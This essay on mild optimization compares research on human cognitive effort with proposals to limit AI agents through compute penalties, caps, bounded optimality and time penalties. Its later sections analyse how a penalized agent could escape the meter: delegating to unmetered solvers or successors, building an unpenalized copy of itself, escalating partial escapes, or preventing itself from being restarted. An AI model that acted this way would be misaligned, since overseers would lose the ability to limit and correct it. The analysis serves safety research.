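In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) measured the cost of mental effort in money. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* describes the procedure. Participants first try every level of the N-back task. They then choose between a small payment for the 1-back and a larger payment for a harder level, from 2-back to 6-back. The experimenter raises the smaller payment when a participant picks the harder task and lowers it when the participant picks the easier one, until the two offers seem equally good. If someone is indifferent between $2.00 for the 3-back and $1.40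 for the 1-back, the extra effort costs that person 60 cents. Westbrook and colleagues found that this cost depended on the memory load, the amount of money on offer, and the participant's age and general inclination to engage in thinking.

People will accept pain to avoid mental effort. Vogel, Otto and Roy (2019), in *Don't Think Too Hard*, had 39 participants choose between painful heat and a demanding mental task, at various levels of each. The more demanding the task, the more often participants chose the heat. Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020), in *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, found the same trade-off, but effort and pain had different effects on how long people took to choose, so the two may influence decisions in different ways.

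Money and pain put very different kinds of thinking on a common scale, which a count of operations can't do. For example, *Wagers for work* (2024) compared the pay that people demanded for slightly different versions of the N-back task. Otto and colleagues concluded that resisting distraction is one of the most costly parts of the task. But all these measures reflect how much people dislike the work, and someone who enjoys puzzles might pay to do more of it.

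### Whether effort is energy

Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, report that the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but accounts for 20% of its energy use at rest, and that working on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%. Most of the brain's energy goes to maintaining its cells and to activity unrelated to the task, such as strengthening memories. Mental effort therefore uses little extra energy, though this might still be why it feels unpleasant.

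The brain runs on about 17 watts, so the extra 5% it uses during concentrated thought is 0.85 watts. Over an hour, that adds up to about 3,000 joules, the energy in a fifth of a gram of sugar. The route planner's chip uses 7,000 joules in a single 10-second decision, which is more than two hours of concentrated thought adds to a person's energy use.

Researchers still disagree about how much the extra energy matters. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes both sides. Blood sugar stays stable during mental tasks, which suggests that the tasks use little energy beyond the baseline. But brain scans show increased activity in particular regions, and in animals mental tasks can deplete the glucose there. These findings are compatible, because energy use can rise in one region while it falls in another. Jamadar and colleagues describe such a shift between the regions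 a task needs and those that are more active at rest.

They also report that the largest change comes when someone starts a task, and that making the task harder produces only subtle further changes. Total energy use therefore poorly explains why people give up money to do a 1-back task instead of a harder 3-back task. On a chip with fixed software, energy use follows the number of operations much more closely.

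A small increase in the brain's total energy use could still be significant for particular cells. Otto and colleagues discuss experiments on flies and mice in which researchers removed a limit on the energy supply of neurons in memory circuits, and the animals' long-term memory improved. This suggests that brains keep some energy use below the level they could sustain, even when food is plentiful.

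Antonius Wiehler and colleagues proposed in 2022 that mental effort is tiring because it causes a build-up of glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to send signals and that can be harmful in excess. Participants spent more than six hours on either hard or easy versions of the same mental tasks. By the end of the day, scans showed that those who had done the hard versions had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlled thought. They had also become more inclined to choose rewards that were quick and easy to get.

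The result is suggestive, but the study had only about 40 participants. It also did not manipulate glutamate directly, so something else about a hard day's work could have changed both the glutamate levels and the participants' choices. The scans measured all the glutamate in a block of tissue, while the proposed harm depends on how much collects between the cells.

### Theories of the cost

Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that felt effort reflects an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. Someone who is counting letters can't also plan a holiday. *When do we experience effort?* explains that, on this theory, the feeling of effort is a signal about whether to continue. Otto and colleagues point out that the value of planning a holiday is the same during a 2-back as during a 3-back, so on the simplest version of the theory both tasks should feel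 equally effortful. The theory can explain why a 3-back feels harder if it leaves less mental capacity free for daydreaming than a 2-back does, but then the prediction depends on how one defines that capacity.

Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen (2013) described how people might weigh such a cost against its benefits. The expected value of control is

EVC(signal, state) = Σ P(outcome | signal, state) × value(outcome) − cost(signal).

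A control signal specifies what to concentrate on and how strongly. The sum runs over the possible outcomes. People are assumed to choose the signal with the highest value. For example, a student could guess an answer, concentrate moderately or concentrate fully.

| Concentration | Chance of success | Cost | Value if success earns $1 | Value if success earns $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $0 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
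| Moderate | 80% | $0.10 | $0.70 | $3.10 |
| Full | 90% | $0.30 | $0.60 | $3.30 |

The student does best by concentrating moderately for $1 and fully for $4. The player at the ticket machine makes the same kind of trade-off.

Some evidence suggests that people decide how long to think in roughly this way. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed over 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where more computation was more useful. This effect was larger in stronger players. But chess players have a clock, so they have a reason to save time even if thinking has no other drawback. Otto and colleagues also note that models like Shenhav's include effort as a drawback without explaining why it is one.

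In 2019, Alexandre Zénon and colleagues proposed that mental effort depends on how far a person has to depart from habit. Let q(a) be the default probability of response a, and p(a) its probability after the person has taken the task into account. The information cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q), the sum of p(a) log₂(p(a)/q(a)) over all responses. The same divergence appears in the mismatch cost of a physical device.

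For example, suppose someone sees the word "red" printed in green ink and, by habit, has a 90% chance of reading the word aloud and a 10% chance of naming the ink. Reliably naming the ink takes log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits, while reliably reading the word takes only 0.15 bits. If practice raises the default probability of naming the ink to 50%, naming it reliably takes only 1 bit. This would help explain why practised tasks feel easier, much as training lets a network replace a search with a single pass. The theory also predicts that choosing among more options takes more effort, since picking one of four equally likely responses takes 2 bits and picking one of eight takes 3.

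*Cognitive effort and active inference* develops a similar account in which effort also depends on how much the choice of action matters. If all actions lead to equally good results, a person has no reason to override a habit and spends little effort, however strong the habit is.

The information theory doesn't easily explain the effort of keeping information in memory. Otto and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred repeatedly replacing the contents of their memory to protecting them from distraction. If effort came only from changing one's beliefs, people should have preferred to keep the same contents. The review also considers network control theory, in which some patterns of brain activity need more energy to reach or maintain because of how the brain's regions connect. This could account for the effort of holding something in memory, but it doesn't specify what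 information the patterns represent.

The N-back task doesn't yet distinguish between these theories. Otto and colleagues simulated the task with small neural networks, some trained on the 1-back and others on the 2-back. The 2-back networks had a larger information cost, were more vulnerable to interference from other activity, and had to move further between patterns of activity. All three theories predicted that the 2-back would take more effort than the 1-back.

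### Model tokens and human response times

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can compare their work with people's on the same problems. Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues did this in 2025 with seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they timed people's answers but counted the models' reasoning tokens, because a model's response time depends too much on its hardware.

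Models tended to write more on problems that took people longer. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report that for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between human time and the number of tokens averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 across the seven kinds. A correlation of 0.57 means that the number of tokens accounts for about a third of the variation in human times. The 0.97 rests on only seven points, and arithmetic and grid puzzles differ so much that many measures would put them in the same order.

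Some of the match could come from reading time, since both people and models may take longer over longer questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested this with 120 people and 160 short stories. Participants read the beginning and end of a story and chose the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between. After correcting for text length, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models, compared with 0.20 for a model without special training in reasoning.

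The match doesn't hold for every task. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), people and models judged 50 items involving made-up words. One model, o4-mini, used more tokens on items that took people longer, but this pattern didn't hold across the models in general.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that a model that writes more may not be thinking more. When they changed the length of a model's reasoning on six of the tasks, its accuracy hardly changed on five of them. They suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to write long answers to difficult questions. De Varda and colleagues reply that they were describing a regularity in behaviour and did not claim that brains and models use the same algorithms.

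Hu and Wang partly defend the comparison. They tested two models on arithmetic problems that differed in only one respect, such as the number of digits. The harder version took more tokens on average in 47 of 48 comparisons, as expected if tokens reflect the work required. They also varied the models' effort setting between low, medium and high, and the correlations with human times barely changed. This is a weak test, since the setting changed the number of tokens only modestly. It seemed to act as an upper limit, with the models' training having already determined how they divided their tokens between problems.

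People and models also differ in when they give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same grid puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, probably because some people gave up early. Models' failed attempts were generally longer than their successful ones and contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually". Each model tried a puzzle only once, so the comparison is between models that solved it and models that did not. The result still suggests that a model can keep generating tokens past the point where many people would have stopped.

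### Charging an AI for departing from a default

People seem to limit their thinking because they dislike mental effort. This dislike seems to weaken with practice, depend on what else they could be doing, and be only loosely related to energy use. An AI may not have this dislike, and the money and pain tests would not work without it. Self-reports would be even less useful from an agent that gains by giving low ratings.

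The information-based measure of effort is easier to apply to an AI, because a designer can calculate it. The designer chooses a default policy, such as a model trained to imitate plans that people approved, and penalises the agent for the divergence between its choices and the default's. Developers already use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning to keep a language model close to its earlier behaviour.

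This penalty measures how far a choice departs from the default, regardless of how much computation went into it. Suppose the route planner's default is to pick each of its 1,000 candidates with equal probability. The penalty for settling on one plan is then log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whether the planner used 10¹⁵ FLOPs to score them all or read the plan's number from a note. If the default already picks a certain plan 99% of the time, the penalty for choosing that plan is only 0.015 bits, even after a search through a trillion alternatives.

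For mild optimization, a limit on deviation from a default may be closer to what a designer wants. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 1% of the default's options deviates by log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. On the ticket machine, a default player would cash in a single random ticket. The player who stops at 0.8 deviates from that by log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and gets one of the dangerous tickets above 0.999 once in 200 games.

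But an agent whose average departure is capped at 2.3 bits need not behave like that player. It could stay within the cap by choosing a dangerous ticket about a third of the time and following the default otherwise. It would have reason to do this if the plans that exploit a mistake in the goal scored far higher than the rest. The choice of default also matters, because an agent incurs no penalty for keeping a harmful habit that the default already has, but does incur one for giving it up.

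## What an agent does when its computation is charged for

Designers who add a compute penalty hope that the agent will compute less and, as a result, optimize less strongly. But the agent could instead move its computation to where it isn't measured, or compute less and still optimize just as strongly.

### Optimization power in bits

To compare computation with optimization, we need a measure of optimization that does not depend on how the agent works. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one. List all the possible outcomes in the order the agent prefers them, and find the share that is at least as good as the outcome x that the agent achieved. The agent's optimization power is then

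log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good as x).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the agent has log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization power. With each additional bit, half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved.

Some outcomes are likely even if nobody aims for them, so we can replace the share of outcomes with the probability of doing at least as well by default. The score depends heavily on the default. For example, a van with 100 stops can visit them in about 2⁵²⁵ orders. The single best order scores 525 bits if the default is a random order, but only 2 bits if the default is an experienced dispatcher who would choose that order one day in four.

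### How many bits a computation buys

The route planner picks the best of 1,000 plans. If the plans are random, roughly one possible plan in 1,000 is at least as good as the winner, so the planner achieves about 10 bits. Picking the best of a million random plans gives about 20 bits but takes a thousand times as much computation. In general, the best of n random plans gives about log₂ n bits, so halving the number of plans searched removes only one bit.

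Such a cut can leave much of the danger in place. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 exploits a mistake in the goal, and that these plans get the highest scores. A planner that considers a million plans is practically certain to choose an exploiting plan. With 1,000 plans, the chance is still 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To bring it down to 1%, the planner would have to consider no more than ten plans.

A better search method weakens the link further. Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices that affect the score independently, which gives about a million possible plans. A blind search must evaluate nearly all of them to be likely to find the best. A planner that uses the independence can test both options for each choice and combine the winners. It achieves the same 20 bits with 40 evaluations, or 4 × 10¹³ FLOPs instead of 10¹⁸. A cap of 10¹⁵ FLOPs would limit the blind search to 10 bits but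 would not affect this planner.

Computation can also vary while the number of bits stays the same. Two agents might each output a string of 40 zeros and ones, and each prefer one string to all the others. Each agent that outputs its favourite has picked one outcome out of 2⁴⁰, which is 40 bits. The first agent's favourite is 40 zeros, which it can simply print. The second agent's favourite is a string that a hash function turns into 40 zeros. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that trial and error is the only known way to reverse it, so the second agent needs about 2⁴⁰ attempts, or a trillion.

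One objection made in reply to *Measuring Optimization Power* is that the measure ignores the number of trials and how many must happen in sequence. Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by saying that effort depends on who is searching, since a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another. That seems right, so a designer can't reliably limit bits of optimization by limiting FLOPs. The designer usually can't limit bits directly either, because nobody can calculate them for most real problems.

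The first computation an agent cuts may all be waste. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) compares the computation an AI agent used on a task with the minimum needed. An agent that uses five times the minimum could cut its computation by 80% and still produce the same result.

An agent that is charged for computation also has a reason to become better at its task. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines a system's grasp as the performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. Grind is success that takes a lot of work. Stored results can improve grasp, as when a chess program looks up a position in a table of solved endgames. Suppose the route planner could use 10²⁰ FLOPs to build a table of partial routes that cut each decision from 10¹⁵ FLOPs to 10¹⁴. Over a million decisions, the table would save 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs on those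 decisions, so a penalty on total computation would give the planner a reason to build it. Once the table was built, the planner could compare ten times as many plans with the same computation.

### What an escape is worth

Suppose an agent maximizes U − λM, where U is its score on the task, M is its measured computation and λ is the penalty per unit of M. Computation that isn't included in M can raise U without adding to the penalty. It might be done by a remote solver, by a successor or in a kind of arithmetic that the meter doesn't record. Using it raises the agent's total whenever the gain in U exceeds the loss from setting it up.

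If the ticket machine charges c per ticket, the player's average net return is 1 − √(2c). If tickets are free, the return can come as close to 1 as the player likes, so avoiding the charge is worth √(2c). This is 0.02 when c is 0.0002, 0.2 when c is 0.02, and 0.5 when c is 0.125. A higher price makes the player buy fewer tickets on average, but it also increases the gain from avoiding the charge.

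A reader of *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* asked why the agent would not build a copy of itself without the penalty on computation. An agent that wants to think efficiently does not necessarily want its successors to do so.

### Reflective stability

A way of choosing is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it would keep it when it could rewrite itself or build a successor. The entry *Mild optimization* treats reflective stability as the key unsolved part of the problem. A satisficer's way of choosing is not reflectively stable, because the satisficer approves of a maximizer's way of choosing as well as its own.

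Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers because they may turn themselves into maximizers. A maximizer does at least as well on average as a satisficer with the same goal, unless others punish it for being a maximizer, so becoming one is an acceptable way for the satisficer to reach its target. It is also the easier way if the satisficer's own strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple.

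One of the replies describes a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would wait for the 10 and expect 9. A satisficer that could commit to a whole strategy in advance would not need to rewrite itself, but it would also refuse the 9 paperclips.

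Kinniment points out that an agent with a compute penalty is an ordinary maximizer whose score includes that penalty. It has no special way of choosing actions that it might discard, so its mildness might be stable by default. However, *Mild optimization* points out that if the penalty is imperfect, the agent can incur little penalty by building a strong optimizer, because doing so may take only limited effort.

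### The self-protection argument

Kinniment accepts that any real penalty will have gaps, but argues that it might work anyway. Most safeguards have to withstand an agent that searches as hard as it can. An agent that tries to minimize its side effects, for example, will look for ways to make the measured effects as small as possible, and so may find flaws in the measure. A compute penalty makes the agent search less. At the first step the agent has not yet delegated anything, so the penalty still applies to all its thinking, and it acts on the first plan that is good enough. If most such plans don't involve an escape, it will probably choose one that doesn't, even though an escape would have scored higher. The penalty can therefore work despite its gaps, provided that it applies while the agent is deciding what to do. Searching less also makes the agent less likely to exploit mistakes in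 the rest of its goal, including ones that nobody has noticed.

The ticket machine shows how strong this protection could be. Suppose that one plan in 5,000 is an escape and that every escape is good enough to accept. At a price of 0.02, the agent accepts any plan in the top fifth, so the chance that it accepts an escape is

(1/5,000) / (1/5) = 1/1,000.

An agent that searched without limit would find an escape every time, so even a flawed penalty reduces the chance of finding one from near certainty to 0.1%.

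But the agent has to choose again at the next step. If the chance of escape is p at every step, the chance of at least one escape in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the results for p = 0.1%.

| Steps | Agents that have escaped |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Kinniment recognises that the probability of escape approaches 1 over time. Once an agent has fully escaped, it is no longer penalised for thinking, so it goes back to maximising and has no reason to return. To keep the chance of escape below 1% over the route planner's million decisions, p would have to be about one in 100 million.

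A higher price doesn't solve the problem. At a price of 0.5, the agent accepts the first plan it thinks of, and one in 5,000 of these plans is an escape. After 1,000 steps, 18% of such agents would have escaped, and their plans until then would have been only average in quality.

Each partial escape makes another more likely. Suppose that each one stops the meter from counting half of the computation it still counts, which halves the effective charge. The agent then searches for longer and accepts a smaller share of plans, so the chance that its choice is another escape rises by a factor of √2. The first escape takes 1,000 steps on average, but the tenth takes about 44. Kinniment warns that such a cycle could cause sharp changes in behaviour that are hard to anticipate. An overseer might see mild behaviour for a long time and then have very little warning before it changes.

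These calculations also assume that few of the plans the agent thinks of are escapes. A capable agent may think of delegation early, as people do when they have too much work. If one plan in ten were an escape, then at a price of 0.02 half of the acceptable plans would be escapes, and the agent would have a 50% chance of escaping at the first step. The argument is therefore most convincing for an agent that has a short task and seldom thinks of delegating. Restarting the agent from a saved copy after every decision would also help, as long as an escape could not leave anything running in the meantime.

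### Deliberation, execution and shutdown

Kinniment doubts that designers could penalize an agent's computation for searching without also penalizing its computation for carrying out the plan. Suppose the route planner loses 0.02 for every 10¹² FLOPs. One plan sends the vans on fixed routes and scores 0.75. Another watches the traffic all day and changes the routes when necessary. It scores 0.9 but uses 10¹³ FLOPs, so the penalty reduces its score to 0.7. The designer wanted the penalty to make the planner stop searching after a few candidates, but it also discourages the planner from watching the traffic. It would equally discourage checks that the vans are not overloaded.

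Exempting execution would create a large loophole, because a plan can consist of further thinking. The planner could quickly adopt the plan "compare a million routes while the vans are loading, then send the best one to the drivers", and the whole comparison would count as execution. Kinniment suggests designing systems in which carrying out a plan takes little computation, or about the same amount for every plan. Such a design might suit a program that answers questions, but not one that has to respond to events all day.

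A penalty on all computation could also lead an agent to turn itself off. Kinniment imagines an agent that has a fixed period to solve puzzles of increasing difficulty and can go back to check its answers. Once it is confident enough, the penalty for further checking outweighs the benefit, so the agent does best to stop computing. If the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, it does best to give up at the start.

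The owner of the pink car wanted an agent that stops when it has finished. But if the penalty covers all the agent's future computation, the agent also has a reason to prevent anyone from starting it again.

### A price or a cap

A price allows an agent to compute as much as it is willing to pay for. A cap sets a maximum and makes everything below it free. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, worked out what the best agent does in each case, using time as the measure. Their agent has a set of decision procedures, each with a known running time t and quality q. If there is a fixed deadline, the agent should use the best procedure that finishes before it. If each second costs c, the agent should use the procedure with the highest value of

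q − ct.

The main example is a machine that sorts letters by reading the postcodes. In the simulation, a neural network that runs for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). If t can take any value, a price of 0.09 per second makes 2.6 seconds the best running time, and the network reads 90% of postcodes correctly. A cap of 2.6 seconds gives the same result, but the two methods respond differently to changes.

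| Change | Price of 0.09 per second | Cap of 2.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 seconds, 90% correct | 2.6 seconds, 90% correct |
| Chip twice as fast | 1.7 seconds, 95% correct | 2.6 seconds, 99% correct |
| Each letter worth ten times as much | 5.1 seconds, 99% correct | 2.6 seconds, 90% correct |

An agent that is charged for computation uses more of it when more of the task score is at stake. This is sensible for sorting letters, but it means that the charge restrains the agent least when an extreme plan would raise the score most. A designer can limit this problem by putting an upper bound on the task score. A cap on computation applies whatever the stakes are, but it gives the agent no reason to stop early, so the agent may use its whole allowance to make a trivial improvement. To set the cap, the designer also has to know roughly how much computation the task needs.

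A cap on computation has a practical advantage over a penalty because a timer can enforce it by cutting the power when the allowance runs out, whatever the agent's goal is. A penalty works only through the agent's objective, and the designer has to decide how much to subtract from the task score for each FLOP.

*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* instead favours having the agent meet a reliability target with as little computation as possible. With a target of 99%, the letter sorter would run for 5.1 seconds. This avoids having to decide how much to charge for computation, and the agent gains nothing by being more reliable than the target requires. But an agent that minimizes its measured computation as hard as it can will look for computation that the measure leaves out.

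### Fixing the machine

Bounded optimality replaces the count of operations with a fixed machine. Russell and Subramanian define the bounded-optimal program for a machine M as

l* = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the average score that program l achieves on M in a set of environments E. The usual definition of a rational agent asks for the best action, however long it takes to find. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it would run out of time long before then. Asking for the best amount of deliberation before each move doesn't solve this, because working out that amount also takes time. Bounded optimality includes all these costs automatically, since everything the program does takes place on M. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. At least one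 of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

Under this definition, the designer chooses the hardware and judges the program by its results, so nobody has to define an operation, separate deliberation from execution or decide how to treat a more efficient algorithm. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* proposes similarly judging an AI agent's decisions by the information, time and resources it had when it made them.

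The designer still needs an agent boundary. If M is the route planner's chip, the remote solver belongs to the environment, and the best program for M will probably use it. A bounded-optimal agent is also not mild, since by definition it does as well as any program on that machine could. A fixed machine limits how much an agent can compute, but a better program will get more optimization out of it. In the letter-sorting simulation, where the next letter arrived at an unpredictable time, the best program ran quick networks first and then slower, more accurate ones. When a letter arrived every ten seconds on average, this program did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

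Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, because it is hard to prove anything about the strict one. A program meets the weaker standard if, in every sufficiently complex environment, it would do at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine, where k is the same for all environments. This standard is useful for theory but too loose for setting a cap. If k were 1,000, for example, it would cover the difference between searching 1,000 plans and searching a million.

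### Charging for time on the clock

In 2019 Linda Linsefors proposed penalizing an AI for physical time. The AI chooses a time T at which its work will be judged, and maximizes

U(T) − λT,

where U(T) scores the state of the world at that time and has an upper and a lower limit. The clock starts when the AI begins to optimize, so thinking and acting cost the same. If U lies between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.01 per hour, the AI never gains by working for more than 100 hours. Suppose it can paint a car pink in 2 hours with a 0.999 chance of success, for a total of 0.979. Spending another 10 hours to raise the chance to 0.9999 would reduce the total to about 0.88, so it stops after one car.

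Linsefors chose physical time because an AI can't avoid it by delegating. An hour passes for the AI whether it does the work itself or gives it to a successor. With physical time, nobody has to count operations or decide which computation belongs to the agent while the work is going on.

However, an AI under time pressure has a reason to use as many machines as it can get, and may prefer drastic actions that work quickly. The formula also ignores what happens after T, so the AI can leave a successor running. If the AI is unsure whether T has passed, it will keep acting in case it has not, even as that becomes less likely, and Linsefors expects its behaviour to become more and more extreme. Linsefors suggests adding a reward for being off at time T, on the condition that a person who saw the state of the world would agree that the AI, its subagents and its successors had all stopped. The designer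 would therefore still need to define a subagent.

A designer could also combine a time penalty with a fixed machine. The route planner's chip delivers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so it can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in 100 hours. This limits the AI's total computation only if the AI cannot use other machines.
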